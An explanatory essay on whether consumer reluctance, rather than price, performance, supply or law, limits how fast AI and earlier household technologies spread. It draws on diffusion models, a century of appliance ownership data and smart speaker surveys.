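# Consumer reluctance as a limit on how quickly capable AI changes daily life

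## What can slow the spread of a new technology into homes

Consumer reluctance is unwillingness to use a product that works, is affordable and is available. It can come from distrust, privacy worries, habit or dislike. Economists, sociologists and marketing researchers study it as one influence on diffusion, the spread of a technology through a population. In their work, a person or household adopts a technology when they start using it.

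Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do many things that most households do not yet use them for. If consumer reluctance explains much of that gap, daily life may change much more slowly than the technology improves. If the cause is instead price, poor performance, short supply or law, the gap could close as soon as those change, whatever people feel about AI today.

Most American homes lack a robot vacuum cleaner, although it does a chore few people enjoy. By 2016, iRobot had sold more than 14 million of its Roomba robot vacuums, at prices starting at $300, Fortune (2016) reported. Yet when YouGov (2025) polled 1,070 American adults in May 2025, only 15% owned a robot vacuum, while 48% owned an upright one. By comparison, smartphones and televisions are each in 97% of US households, according to CTA's *2026 U.S. Consumer Technology Ownership & Market Potential* (2026), a survey by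 the electronics industry's trade body.

### Four possible causes

A new machine may spread slowly because it does its job badly. The owner of a robot vacuum that stops at the stairs and jams on stray socks has to tidy the floor beforehand and finish with an upright vacuum. Software that does well on tests can also do poorly in practice. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of an AI model that passes the bar exam, and points out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions.

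A new technology may cost too much. Its cost includes complements, the other things it needs to be useful, such as running water for a washing machine, and these can cost more than the product itself. Hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s, is the most closely studied example of how an innovation spreads. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) lists what a farmer needed to get the full benefit from it: chemical fertilizer and tanks to hold it, more water and perhaps a new well, a way to kill the extra weeds, and enough cash to buy seed again after a failed harvest. A farmer without these could have good reason not to plant the seed, even if he knew all about it.

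A new technology may spread slowly because it is not yet on sale or because the law restricts it. Good hybrid seed reached the Corn Belt in the early 1930s but the South only in the mid-1940s, because breeders had to develop separate strains for each locality and started where the market was largest. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, warned against blaming southern farmers for being slow without considering this. Governments can also restrict sales deliberately. Scott and Pavlisa (2025), in *Labor-Saving Durables, Women's Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy*, describe how postwar British governments used heavy sales taxes and credit rules to restrain sales of household appliances.

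A new technology may also spread slowly because people don't want it, and only this cause is consumer reluctance. Someone who dislikes the idea of a camera rolling around the bedroom is reluctant, while someone who borrows a neighbour's cleaning robot and returns it because it misses the corners has judged its performance.

YouGov also asked which type of vacuum people would choose if price were no concern, and 18% chose a robot, compared with 28% who chose an upright. The 18% is not strictly comparable with the 15% who own a robot, since a household can own several vacuums and the question allowed one choice. Still, it suggests that price is not the main obstacle. The answers do not distinguish people who think the robots clean badly from people who would not want one however well it cleaned. Replacement habits also delay adoption, since 48% of adults replace a vacuum only when it breaks.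 A household waiting for its old vacuum to break may be happy to buy a robot next year, but ownership figures do not distinguish it from a reluctant one.

### Ownership, any use and regular use

Estimates of how far a technology has spread depend on what the survey counts. It may count households that own the product, people who use it at least sometimes, or only people who use it regularly, such as daily.

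Different measures of AI use can give very different figures. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 49% ever use chatbots (conversational AI products such as ChatGPT) and 24% use them daily. The survey therefore supports saying either that AI has reached about half of US adults or that about three-quarters don't use a chatbot daily. The share of work hours is smaller still. Narayanan, who expects AI to take decades to spread, as earlier technologies did, cites an earlier estimate that 40% of US adults use generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code on request) and an estimate that it accounts for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

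Ownership of a device tends to overstate how much people use it. A US government energy survey found that 47 million households, or 36%, had a smart speaker in 2024, as reported in CleanTechnica's *More U.S. Homes Used LEDs Over Other Bulb Types For Indoor Lighting* (2026). Nearly 14 million of them, or about 11% of all households, used it to control lights. Smart speaker ownership would therefore overstate this form of home automation by a factor of about three.

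People also leave ordinary machines unused. EIA's *Appliances in U.S. homes, by home size, 2024* (2026), which draws on the same government survey, shows that 20.6 million of the roughly 116 million homes with a range use their oven zero times a week. Presumably distrust explains few of these cases. Over 19% of American homes that had a dishwasher in 2020 did not use it. The reasons for this are more mixed, and FOX 5 Atlanta's *20% of U.S. households with a dishwasher don't even use it* mentions explanations from cultural differences to distrust of technology.

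Estimates of ownership also depend on who is surveyed and what counts as a robot vacuum. In a poll that a home-security company commissioned, 22% of 5,000 homeowners had one, according to Stacker's *More than eight in 10 American homes now contain smart tech* (2025). YouGov's 15% covers all adults, including renters. Pew Research Center's 13% covers only robot vacuums with AI features. Sales totals are a poor guide to ownership because they include replacements for broken machines.

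### The S-shaped curve

The share of a population that has adopted a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. Growth is slow at first, fastest near the middle, and slow again as the curve levels off. Griliches found this pattern for hybrid corn in almost every part of the United States, and for farm machines such as combines and corn pickers.

He summarised each region's curve with three numbers: the date at which it began (origin), its speed (slope) and the share at which it levelled off (ceiling). They varied a lot between regions. Parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage under hybrid seed by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. The ceiling was close to 100% in most of the Corn Belt. It was between 30% and 60% in the western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, where yields were so low and variable that the seed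 was profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

Griliches explained Alabama's late start with hybrid corn mostly by supply, and Nebraska's low ceiling on adoption by profit, rather than by farmers' backwardness or stubbornness. He acknowledged that farmers were doubtful, and almost none planted all of their corn with hybrid seed in the first year they tried it. But they switched faster where the gain per farm was larger, which he explained partly by the shorter time it takes to notice a big difference. On this account, doubt slows adoption most when the benefit is small.

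### The Bass model

The standard formula for the S-curve in marketing comes from Frank Bass, who introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on eleven household products. In this model the number of new adopters in year t is

n(t) = [p + q × N(t)/m] × [m − N(t)]

Here N(t) is the number who have already adopted and m is the ceiling, the number who ever will. The term in the second bracket is therefore the number of eventual adopters still to come. The first bracket is the chance that any one of them adopts this year, and it has two parts:

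- p is adoption from outside influence, such as advertising. It stays the same however many people already have the product.
- q is adoption through other users, by word of mouth or by seeing the product in a friend's house. The formula multiplies it by the share of eventual adopters who already have the product, so it counts for nothing on the first day and for most near the end.

If p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 a year, an eventual adopter's chance of adopting at launch is 1% a year. Once half of the eventual adopters have the product, the chance for each of the rest is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 21% a year. New adoptions then decline because fewer people remain to adopt.

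The marketing notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* give the time at which new adoptions peak as

t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

In the Bass diffusion model, new adoptions peak after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, where p is the yearly rate at which people adopt independently and q measures the influence of earlier adopters. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, the peak comes after about 9 years. If q is only 0.2, it comes after about 14 years. The formula does not include m, the total number of eventual adopters, so a lower m reduces the final level of adoption but does not change when the peak comes.

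Reluctance can lower q or m. If people need more reassurance from friends before they try something, q is lower and adoption comes later. If some people will never have the thing in the house, m is lower and adoption stops at a lower level. The table shows three cases, with ceilings invented for illustration.

| | Peak of new adoptions | Adopted by year 5 | By year 10 | By year 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
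| q = 0.4, ceiling 90% | year 9 | 13% | 53% | 89% |
| q = 0.2, ceiling 90% (delay) | year 14 | 7% | 23% | 68% |
| q = 0.4, ceiling 40% (cap) | year 9 | 6% | 24% | 40% |

After ten years, the delayed technology and the capped one are in almost the same share of homes, and each is gaining about 4 percentage points a year. By year 20, the delayed technology is in two-thirds of homes, while the capped one has stalled at 40%. Real data are noisy, so a forecaster in year 10 would struggle to tell which of the two they were looking at.

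In the same notes, average estimates of q range from 0.38 to 0.53, so a q of 0.4 is ordinary and 0.2 is low. Average estimates of p range from 0.0007 to 0.03. *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives 16 years as the usual time to peak sales in developed countries.

The Bass model has well-known weaknesses. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, note that researchers have mostly fitted it to products that succeeded, so forecasts by analogy are too optimistic. The basic model fixes the ceiling on the number of eventual adopters, assumes that existing users can only encourage adoption, and ignores complementary products. It therefore leaves out frightening stories about a product, which are one obvious way for reluctance to spread. Lilien and colleagues also recommend estimating the ceiling separately, for instance by surveying people's long-term purchase intentions. A forecaster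 who does that treats what people say they will do as a permanent limit, which is only as accurate as people's predictions of their own behavior.

A low p or q also doesn't have to mean that consumers are wary. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) found in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* that household products that took longer to get from development to market also had a lower p and a later sales peak. A slow start may come from something about the product that was there years before any consumer saw it.

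Price changes can also affect the fitted coefficients. *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables* (Bass, Krishnan and Jain, 1994) extends the model to include price and advertising, with the original model as a special case. The extension multiplies the yearly chance of adoption by a factor that depends on the percentage change in price. If the price falls by the same percentage every year, that factor is constant. If the factor is 1.2, p and q both appear 20% larger than they would at a steady price, and adoption still follows a Bass curve exactly. Someone who fitted the original formula would therefore attribute the effect of the falling price to advertising and word of mouth.

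### The threshold model

Adoption can also follow an S-curve without imitation. Griliches tied the speed of adoption to profit but, as David points out, did not model how an individual farmer chose. David modelled that choice in the 1960s for the mechanical reaper in the American Midwest. A reaper was a large fixed expense that saved labour at harvest, so it paid only on farms that grew enough grain. As the machine improved and became cheaper relative to the labour it replaced, the break-even farm size fell and smaller farms bought reapers. In this model, every farmer knows all about the reaper from the start, and those who have not bought one are right not to, because their farms are still too small for it to pay.

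The same reasoning applies to a household, which buys once the benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose the median household values a cleaning robot at $500, while some households value it at far more and others at far less. The price starts at $5,000 and falls at a continuous rate of 20% a year. About 1% of households buy one at launch. By year 5 the price is about $1,840 and 7% of households have one. By year 10 the price is $680 and 35% have one, and by year 20 it is $92 and 97% have one.

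That is an S-curve, and David shows why. Let D be the share that has adopted. If households' valuations follow a particular bell-like distribution (the log-logistic) and the price falls at a constant rate λ, then

ln[D/(1 − D)] = constant + γλt

where γ is larger the more alike the valuations are. This is the equation of a logistic curve, the textbook S, with a growth rate of γλ. In the robot example γ is 2 and λ is 0.2, so the growth rate is 0.4. A Bass model with p = 0, q = 0.4, a ceiling of 100% and the same 1% of households at the start traces the identical curve, point for point. In one story people copy their neighbours; in the other they ignore their neighbours and watch the price. David's term for such models is "observationally equivalent".

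Reluctance fits into the threshold model as an extra cost. A household might be willing to pay $500 for clean floors but want $200 to put up with a robot's camera in the house. It would then buy the robot when the price fell to $300, a few years later than it would have without the dislike. If it wanted $600 to put up with the camera, it would not take the robot even for free. So the same dislike can delay adoption or cap it, depending on how useful the product is. If the robot were better, some households that would never have bought it would buy it late.

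### Why the curve does not identify the cause

The finer shape of the adoption curve might still give some sign of the cause. Young (2006) examined this in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* by comparing five explanations of slow adoption: people put it off (inertia), they hear of the product from users (contagion), they wait until enough others have it (conformity), they wait for evidence that it works for others (social learning), or outside conditions such as price change until it suits them (moving equilibrium, which is David's model). He let people differ in almost any way and asked what each explanation still implied.

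Some explanations for gradual adoption limit the shape the adoption curve can take. Inertia alone never produces an S-shaped curve, because the least hesitant people adopt first and the number of new adopters falls from the first day. Contagion cannot make adoption speed up once half of the population has adopted. But falling prices can produce almost any rising curve, and Young concludes that this model has "no predictive power" unless one knows both the price at which each person would adopt and the path of the price. He describes analyzing these curves as no substitute for good data on individuals.

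Consumer reluctance is hard to identify because it can slow adoption in several ways. A distrustful person might put off buying, wait for neighbours to try the technology first, want more evidence, or hold out for a lower price. Each of these would affect the pattern of adoption differently, and people who aren't distrustful do the same things for other reasons.

### Observations that can show reluctance

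If a price cut brings in many new buyers, price was holding them back. Scott and Pavlisa found that lower prices, largely the result of lower sales taxes, considerably sped up the spread of major appliances in 1970s Britain. A weak response is harder to interpret, because people may not want the product or may still lack a complement to it.

When a product is free, price cannot be the reason people don't use it. Several chatbots have free versions, and 60% of Americans who do not use chatbots attribute this to disinterest rather than a lack of access or technical ability, according to Pew research reported by The Next Web (2026). That group is about 31% of all adults. "Disinterest" is a vague answer, which could come from a retired person who has nothing to ask a chatbot or from someone who finds the whole idea repellent. Researchers would still need to find out whether a chatbot would have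 been useful to the people who turned it down.

**Abandonment after purchase.** People who buy a product and then stop using it have already overcome its price, limited supply and their own first doubts. They probably stopped because of something they learned by living with it, and their reasons are better evidence than those of people who never tried it. Some of these reasons, such as unease about what a home robot records, are reluctance, while others, such as the robot getting stuck, are about performance. If wary people who try a product mostly keep it, their reluctance was about starting, and a free trial or a gift might be enough to end it.

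**Differences between similar people.** The most direct evidence comes from comparing people who have the same income, live in similar homes and face the same prices, but differ in how much they trust the product. Griliches thought that personality and social background affected which farmers adopted first, but that these differences largely cancelled out between areas, so area-level data would miss them. He also had trouble separating "poor people" from "poor corn", since the two nearly always came together. Comparisons by age have the same problem. In Britain in 1953, ownership of household appliances peaked among people aged 35 to 44 and fell substantially after that, which Scott and Pavlisa attributed to older households' settled routines. But retired people also tend to have less money, and a simple comparison of age groups cannot separate the effect of habit from that of income.

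## Household appliances: what a century of adoption records shows

American and British households have bought electrical appliances for about a century, long enough to show whether an appliance that spread slowly kept spreading or leveled off too early. The first ten years of figures are often not enough to tell. Most appliances with long records succeeded, as did most products that researchers fit to the Bass model.

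### Ownership in the United States and Britain

The table gives the share of homes that owned each appliance, whether or not anyone used it.

| | United States | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio | 96% (1953) | – |
| Television | 47% (1953), 99% (1971) | – |
| Refrigerator | 1% (1925), over 60% (1940), 89% (1953) | 8% (1953), 15% (1959), 60% (1969), 96% (1981) |
| Washing machine | 24% (1925), over 60% (1940), 76% (1953), 92% (1971) | 10% (1953), 29% (1959), 96% (about 2007) |
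| Dishwasher | 3% (1953), 27% (1971), about 68% (before 2020) | 38% (about 2007), 44% (2014) |
| Microwave oven | on sale for homes from the 1970s | 91% (about 2007), 92% (2014) |

The American figures for 1925 and 1940 come from Scott (2020), *"Forced Selling", Domesticity, and the Diffusion of Washing-Machines in Inter-War America*, and cover only homes with electricity. Those for 1953 and 1971 are less reliable because they come from a table that pauluk (2004), a contributor to an electricians' forum, copied from an old book. The British figures up to 1981 come from Scott and Pavlisa. The later ones are official statistics from the UK Housing Review, with those for 2014 taken from its *Tenure, cars, consumer durables and second dwellings in Great Britain*.

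Washing machines took about 28 years, from 1925 to 1953, to spread from roughly a fifth of American homes to three-quarters. They may have taken longer, since Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2001), in *Engines of Liberation*, cite a trade estimate that 36% of wired homes already had one in 1926. The refrigerator started later and overtook the washing machine in 1940, so it covered most of the same range in under 15 years. In Britain the refrigerator took about a dozen years, from around 1960 to the early 1970s, if ownership rose steadily between surveys.

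Dishwashers spread much more slowly. They probably passed 20% of American homes in the 1960s, and more than 40 years later they had reached only about 68%, according to Reviewed's *Survey says 1 in 5 Americans don't use their dishwashers*. In Britain, fewer than half of homes had one in 2014.

### Entertainment and housework

In 1953, more American homes had a vacuum cleaner (59%) than a television (47%). By 1971, more had a television (99%) than a vacuum cleaner (92%). In *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, Bowden and Offer (1994) found that appliances for entertainment had spread faster than appliances for housework in both the United States and Britain since the 1920s.

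Bowden and Offer argue that people wanted entertainment more than relief from housework. An hour of television gives more pleasure than an hour less of housework, and the whole family can enjoy it, whereas a washing machine mainly helped the wife. Entertainment appliances also improved quickly, and the "electronic arousal" they provided kept getting cheaper. So a family may have put off buying a washing machine because it bought a television first, not because it distrusted the machine.

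Price is an obvious rival explanation, but it fits poorly. Scott points out that in 1940 the average American refrigerator cost more than twice as much as the average washing machine and cost more to run, yet refrigerators were spreading faster. The fall in price that economists have measured best also came too late to explain how refrigerators reached most American homes. Adamopoulou, Greenwood and Guner report in *The household equipment revolution* that the working time needed to buy a refrigerator of given quality fell by 8.1% a year between 1949 and 1983, or about 94% in total. But 89% of American homes already had a refrigerator by 1953.

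Its low price probably helped the electric iron spread. In 1926, 71% of wired American homes had an iron, about twice the share with a washing machine, according to trade estimates. Ironing is housework, so the iron is an exception to Bowden and Offer's rule.

The lack of wiring and plumbing explains more of the slow adoption of appliances than consumer reluctance does. Only 24% of American houses had running water in 1890, and electricity was scarce and expensive before the 1930s. AEF's *Advertising to the American Woman 1900–1999* (2016) describes many Americans of the 1920s as wary of electricity and attributes this to the cost of running an electric home. An opinion poll at the time might have recorded that wariness as distrust of a new technology, even though much of it was concern about the bill.

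But a vacuum cleaner and a television both need only a socket, so neither wiring nor plumbing can explain why television overtook.

British pensioners are a useful check because they were mostly poor, and old and poor people tend to adopt new technology late. In 1974, among pensioner households that depended mainly on the state pension, 90% had a television, 65% had a refrigerator and only 46% had a washing machine, according to official figures in Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament. Since most had a television, they evidently had no general objection to new machines in the home. Some of the gap between televisions and washing machines reflects need, since a widow living alone has little laundry but as much time for television as anyone else.

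### Refrigerators and washing machines in postwar Britain

In 1959, only 15% of homes in England and Wales had a refrigerator, compared with 75% in Australia, where income per head was almost the same. Scott and Pavlisa attribute the gap mainly to the cost of refrigerators for British buyers, including the effects of tax and credit rules, although it could look like a lack of interest.

In early 1951 a man in manual work earned about £8 a week. The average electric refrigerator cost £72.50, about nine weeks' wages, and the average electric washing machine cost £44.20, about five and a half. By 1959 wages had risen to £13.20, but a semi-automatic washing machine cost around £120, about nine weeks' pay, and buyers on credit often had to put down half of the price. Better-off families could do without either appliance by telephoning the grocer, whose boy delivered by bicycle the same day, and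 sending their washing to a laundry.

Scott and Pavlisa's household evidence starts with a 1953 savings survey of 2,098 "income units", meaning single adults or groups who pooled their income. About 10% owned a washing machine and 8% a refrigerator. Scott and Pavlisa used logistic regression to estimate how the probability of ownership varied with each household characteristic when the others were held constant. The characteristics were income, housing tenure, occupation, age, household size, number of children, region and town size.

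Income mattered most. A 10% higher income went with a 0.7 percentage point higher chance of owning a washing machine and a 0.9 point higher chance of owning a refrigerator. These effects were large relative to ownership, since few people had either machine. By these estimates, doubling a family's income would raise its chance of owning a washing machine by about 5 points, which is half the average ownership rate. Housing also mattered, with 23% of outright homeowners having a washing machine compared with 8% of private tenants. Homeowners tended to have more modern houses with bigger kitchens.

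Scott and Pavlisa also found that in the 1953 survey, families in which the wife earned more relative to her husband did not own more labour-saving machines, though many incomes were missing. They found no such effect in the official expenditure surveys of 1969 to 1981 either. The effect would be expected if husbands controlled the money and preferred a television to a machine that made washing easier.

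They did find that a pound of the wife's earnings counted for about twice as much as a pound of the husband's. An extra £10 earned by the wife went with a 0.19 point higher chance of owning a washing machine, against 0.08 points for an extra £10 earned by the husband. In the later surveys, the wife's hourly pay was the best predictor of this kind. Families seem to have bought these machines when the wife could earn more for her time, rather than when she gained more say over the budget.

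**Taxes and credit controls.** The purchase tax, which governments used to hold down demand and protect the pound, was between 50% and about 66% of the wholesale price from 1951 to early 1958. Vacuum cleaner ownership suggests that British households would have bought more appliances if they could. Vacuum cleaners were the cheapest of the three appliances in the 1959 comparison, and 71% of homes in England and Wales had one, the same share as in Australia. Scott and Pavlisa conclude that the British had "no innate aversion" to electrical labour-saving appliances, though strictly the figure shows this only for vacuum cleaners, and people who welcomed those could still have disliked other appliances.

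British sales in the 1950s are also evidence that buyers were not holding back on principle. Needleman, in *The Demand for Domestic Appliances*, calculated that combined sales of televisions, refrigerators, washing machines and vacuum cleaners grew by 16.5% a year over the decade, while total consumer demand grew by 2.2%.

Scott and Pavlisa date the acceleration to the 1970s, when sales taxes fell and new laws required equal pay. Their refrigerator figures fit an earlier date better. Ownership rose by about 46 percentage points between 1959 and 1969 and by 36 points between 1969 and 1981, though by then fewer households were still without one. The largest tax cut also came earlier, between April 1958 and April 1959, when the government reduced the rate from 60% to 25%. The timing still supports the view that tax held purchases back, but it suggests that the changes of the 1970s contributed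 less than Scott and Pavlisa's dating implies.

The best sign of reluctance in the 1953 survey is the fall in ownership after age 44, which Scott and Pavlisa attribute to inertia. Only 4% of retired and unoccupied people had a washing machine, but they also had less money, and many had less to wash. In the 1969–1981 surveys, each additional household member raised the chance of owning a washing machine by 6 or 7 percentage points, other things being equal.

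Need may also explain some differences between occupations. Skilled manual workers were about 4 percentage points more likely than teachers to own a washing machine. Scott and Pavlisa think this may be because manual workers' clothes got dirtier, though owning such things may also have carried more prestige among them.

None of these regressions includes a measure of what people thought of the machines. Dislike could account for some of the differences between households that the models fail to explain, as could kitchen size, health and help from a mother-in-law. Lasting refusal cannot have been widespread, because refrigerators reached 96% of British homes by 1981. Reluctance may have delayed adoption in Britain by some years, but it did not reduce the eventual share of homes with a refrigerator by more than a few percentage points.

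### Washing machines in the American South

The evidence that consumer reluctance slowed adoption is much stronger for washing machines in the American South. Many white Southern families could afford one and lived where salesmen would bring it to the door, but they did not want it. In 1947, 36% of urban families in the South had a washing machine, compared with 61% nationally. Scott traces this to a belief, left over from slavery, that heavy laundry was beneath a white woman's dignity. Even white families of modest means paid Black women to do their washing, which they could afford because those women had few other jobs open to them and earned very little.

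Other explanations fit the evidence less well here than in Britain. Lack of space, for instance, kept washing machines out of New England's cities but explains little in the South. The machines of the 1930s needed rinse tubs beside them that could triple the floor area they took up. Among New England families with incomes of $3,000 to $3,500, ownership was 8% in the biggest cities, 37% in large ones, 54% in medium-sized ones and 64% in small ones. Among Southern families with the same income, ownership was 12% in large cities and 14% in medium-sized ones, even though homes were roomier in the smaller cities.

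Southern families objected to doing their own laundry, even with a machine, but not to appliances in general. In the South's large cities, refrigerator ownership rose from 16% among families with incomes of $750 to $1,000 a year to 68% among those with $5,000 to $7,500, and vacuum cleaner ownership rose from 8% to 83%. Income made little difference to washing machine ownership.

Washing machine manufacturers worked hard to overcome resistance across the country. Maytag, the industry leader, offered a free wash in the customer's home and expected six demonstrations to lead to three machines left on trial and one sale. Door-to-door selling brought in 70–75% of sales at Easy, a rival firm, in the 1920s. Dealers in Alabama appealed to white customers' racial prejudice by asking whether they wanted their clothes in a Black washerwoman's house. Even so, Maytag closed its Atlanta branch in 1930,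 five years after opening it.

In 1940, a trade magazine sorted American women without washing machines by how they got their laundry done. It considered about a quarter of those who sent it out hopeless prospects, saying that such a woman "wouldn't have a washing machine as a gift". These women had a good reason for their reluctance. Until automatic machines appeared in the late 1930s, the user had to stay beside the tub and feed each item through a powered wringer between stages. A commercial laundry did the whole job, so a washing machine meant more work for a family that could pay to send its laundry out.

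A social attitude specific to the South held washing machines back, and so did the machines themselves, which at the time did only half the job. Scott credits affordable automatic machines with finally overtaking the laundries in the 1950s. By 1971, 92% of American homes had a washing machine, so there can't have been much refusal left in the South. The attitude presumably weakened partly because cheap servants became scarcer, and not only because the machines improved.

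### British dishwashers

The dishwasher looks like the best example of an appliance that people have continued to dislike. *Manual dishwashing habits* reports a British trial in which people took 60 minutes on average to wash a full dishwasher load by hand and 9 minutes to load and unload a machine. Washing by hand also used 49 litres of water, compared with 13 for the machine, and left the dishes slightly less clean. Yet ownership has risen slowly, from 38% of British households in about 2007 to 44% in 2014 and 46% in a later edition of the UK Housing Review.

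Some Britons object to dishwashers. A columnist in The Independent wrote that her mother would think it nearly sinful to own a machine for a job she could do herself, and cited a survey in which 56% claimed to find washing up relaxing. This is weak evidence about purchases, because people without a dishwasher have good reason to accept washing up by hand.

New Statesman (2022) acknowledges a real affection for washing up by hand but attributes Britain's slow adoption of dishwashers more to a lack of space. British homes usually have the washing machine in the kitchen, where it takes the space a dishwasher would need, while homes on the Continent and in North America more often have a utility room for it. If this explanation is right, surveys of attitudes to dishwashers would miss a cause of their slow adoption.

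Differences in dishwasher ownership by tenure and income are consistent with a shortage of space and money. Among council tenants, 13% have a dishwasher and 93% have a washing machine, so most buy one large appliance that needs plumbing but not a second. Among owners with a mortgage, 64% have a dishwasher and practically all have a washing machine. In 2018, 20% of the poorest tenth of households had a dishwasher, compared with 84% of the richest tenth, according to Statista's *Percentage of households with a dishwasher in the United Kingdom*.

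These figures allow a rough upper estimate of reluctance. Suppose that the 16% of rich households without a dishwasher all go without because they dislike the machines, and that dislike is equally common at all incomes. Dislike would then explain 16 percentage points of the 54% of British households without one, or a little under a third. The true share could be lower, because some rich people live alone or in small flats, or higher, if poorer or older households dislike the machines more than rich ones do.

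A second estimate comes from American homes, where roughly one in five dishwasher owners seldom or never run the machine. According to Reviewed, about 68% of homes have a dishwasher but only about 55% use one every week. Neither price nor space explains why the other owners leave theirs idle. Some live alone and eat out, and others prefer to wash by hand. The two estimates are based on different questions in different countries, but both suggest that between a tenth and a fifth of households might simply prefer washing by hand.

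Few people let fear keep them from buying a microwave oven, though it cooks food with radiation and might have met more resistance than other appliances. The early restaurant models stood six feet high and cost $2,000 to $3,000. Home versions arrived in the 1970s, and Adamopoulou and colleagues report that the price, adjusted for quality, had fallen by 60% by 1980. The microwave became a small, cheap box that sits on a worktop and needs only a socket. By about 2007, 91% of British households and 90% of council tenants had one.

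### Whether appliances reduced housework

Decades can pass between when people buy a machine and when it changes how they live. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek argued that American women's housework hours had barely changed since 1926, even though almost every known domestic appliance had spread. Jonathan Gershuny and John Robinson replied that domestic technology had significantly cut the hours women spent on routine housework between 1965 and 1985.

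Greenwood and colleagues prefer figures that show a much larger drop, from 58 hours a week of cooking, laundry and cleaning for the average household in 1900 to 18 in 1975. The disagreement is partly about what to count, since broader measures also include shopping and childcare, which no appliance of the period did much to shorten.

The trend in housework hours also depends on which women are averaged. Vanek's data for 1965–66 gave about 26 hours a week for mothers with jobs and 55 for those without, and she found both figures stable over time. Greenwood and colleagues point out that average hours must still have fallen, because more women took jobs. In a rough calculation using Vanek's figures, the average falls from about 53 hours when 7% of married women have jobs, as in the 1920s, to about 37 when 61% do, as at the end of the century. This happens even if hours within each group stay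 the same. The calculation cannot show whether appliances enabled women to take jobs or whether women with jobs found ways to do less at home.

**The farm laundry study.** Direct measurements of time saved are rare. In 1945–46 the Rural Electrification Authority, a US government body, timed 12 farm wives doing laundry with and without electrical equipment and gave them pedometers. Its detailed results are for one of them, a Mrs Verett of Floydada, Texas:

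| For a 38 lb load | Before | With electrical equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Washing | about 4 hours | 41 minutes |
| Ironing | about 4.5 hours | 1.75 hours |
| Walking while washing | 3,181 feet | 332 feet |
| Walking while ironing | 3,122 feet | 333 feet |

The total time spent washing and ironing fell from 8.5 hours to under 2.5, a saving of about 70%. The electric washing machine cannot have produced all of that saving. Mrs Verett already had a gas-powered washing machine, and she received a dryer, an electric iron, a water system and a water heater along with the electric one, so the saving came from the whole set. The results also come from a single user and appeared in *Electrical Merchandising*, a magazine for people who sold appliances.

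The study measured time per load, whereas Vanek was interested in time per week. With the new equipment, Mrs Verett could have washed three and a half times as much laundry before using up the time it saved. Families raised their standards of cleanliness over the century, which is the usual explanation for why the hours stayed long even though the machines worked well.

Machines could also bring work back into the home. When a family replaced the commercial laundry with a washing machine, the wife spent more hours on housework, however good the machine was. In Britain the share of households using laundries or launderettes fell from 43% in the late 1940s to 28% in 1968. Scott and Pavlisa also cite Gershuny's finding that middle-class British women did more housework in the mid-1960s than in the mid-1930s because they had lost their servants. Working-class women, who had never had servants,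 did less from 1950 onward. An average over both groups could stay level while daily life changed a great deal in each.

Nobody in the original dispute had data on which households owned which machines, so they compared years and assumed that later households owned more. Wajcman (2004), in *Appliances and their impact*, used a 1997 Australian survey that recorded both appliances and time use. Women in homes with the machines rarely did less unpaid work than women in homes without them, and sometimes did more. This is better evidence than a comparison of decades, but households with a lot of cooking and washing are the most likely to buy the equipment, so owners might have spent even longer without it.

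Ownership figures also don't show how good the machines were. In 1965, 90% of American families with an employed wife owned a washing machine, but more of them had a non-automatic one (52%) than an automatic one (40%). Among full-time housewives, 98% had a washing machine and all had a refrigerator, so adoption of both appliances was complete by the usual measure, yet these women still did 55 hours of housework a week.

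Daily life changed later. Adamopoulou and colleagues report that in "Middletown", the Indiana town that the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd studied, 87% of housewives spent more than four hours a day on housework in 1924, compared with 14% in 1999. Appliances were only one reason. In Britain, Scott and Pavlisa also point to the contraceptive pill, smaller families and the equal pay law of 1970, which raised what women could earn in an hour not spent on housework.

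## Smart speakers: fast early sales, then about a third of Americans

Amazon began selling the Echo, the first popular smart speaker, in the United States in November 2014. A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and a voice assistant, software that answers spoken requests. Amazon's assistant is called Alexa, and Google and Apple sell rival speakers. A smart speaker needs only a power socket and an internet connection, so it avoids the plumbing and space problems that slowed the adoption of washing machines and dishwashers. It also puts a microphone in the living room, so it is a good product for studying consumer reluctance.

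### Ownership since 2017

Edison Research, an American polling firm, has asked people aged 12 and over about smart speakers every year since 2017. The table, from Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026), shows the share who own one.

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7% | 18% | 23% | 27% | 33% | 35% | 36% | 34% | 35% | 39% |

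Smart speaker ownership rose by 26 percentage points between 2017 and 2021, but by only 2 points over the next four years. Americans kept buying other connected devices between 2021 and 2025, as smart TV ownership rose from 61% to 75% and smartwatch ownership from 18% to 27%, according to Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2025* (2025).

Sales figures make early adoption of smart speakers look faster than ownership figures do. According to NPR and Edison Research's *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2019* (2019), the number of smart speakers in American homes grew by 78% during 2018, to 118.5 million. But only 14 million of the 53 million adult owners were new that year, so the number of owners grew by about 36%. Much of the remaining growth in speakers came from people buying a second or third one for another room.

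The jump to 39% in 2026 is hard to interpret because Edison changed its method. In 2025 it interviewed 5,020 people, about a fifth of them by telephone. In 2026 it interviewed 2,050, all online, and half of them came from a non-random sample. Smart TV ownership also jumped, by 6 points, which might mean that the new sample was keener on gadgets, although smartphone ownership did not change. A month later, Pew Research Center found that 35% of US adults had a smart speaker, close to the 36% of households in the government's 2024 energy survey. Ownership therefore leveled off at about a third from around 2022, and it is not yet clear whether it has started to rise again.

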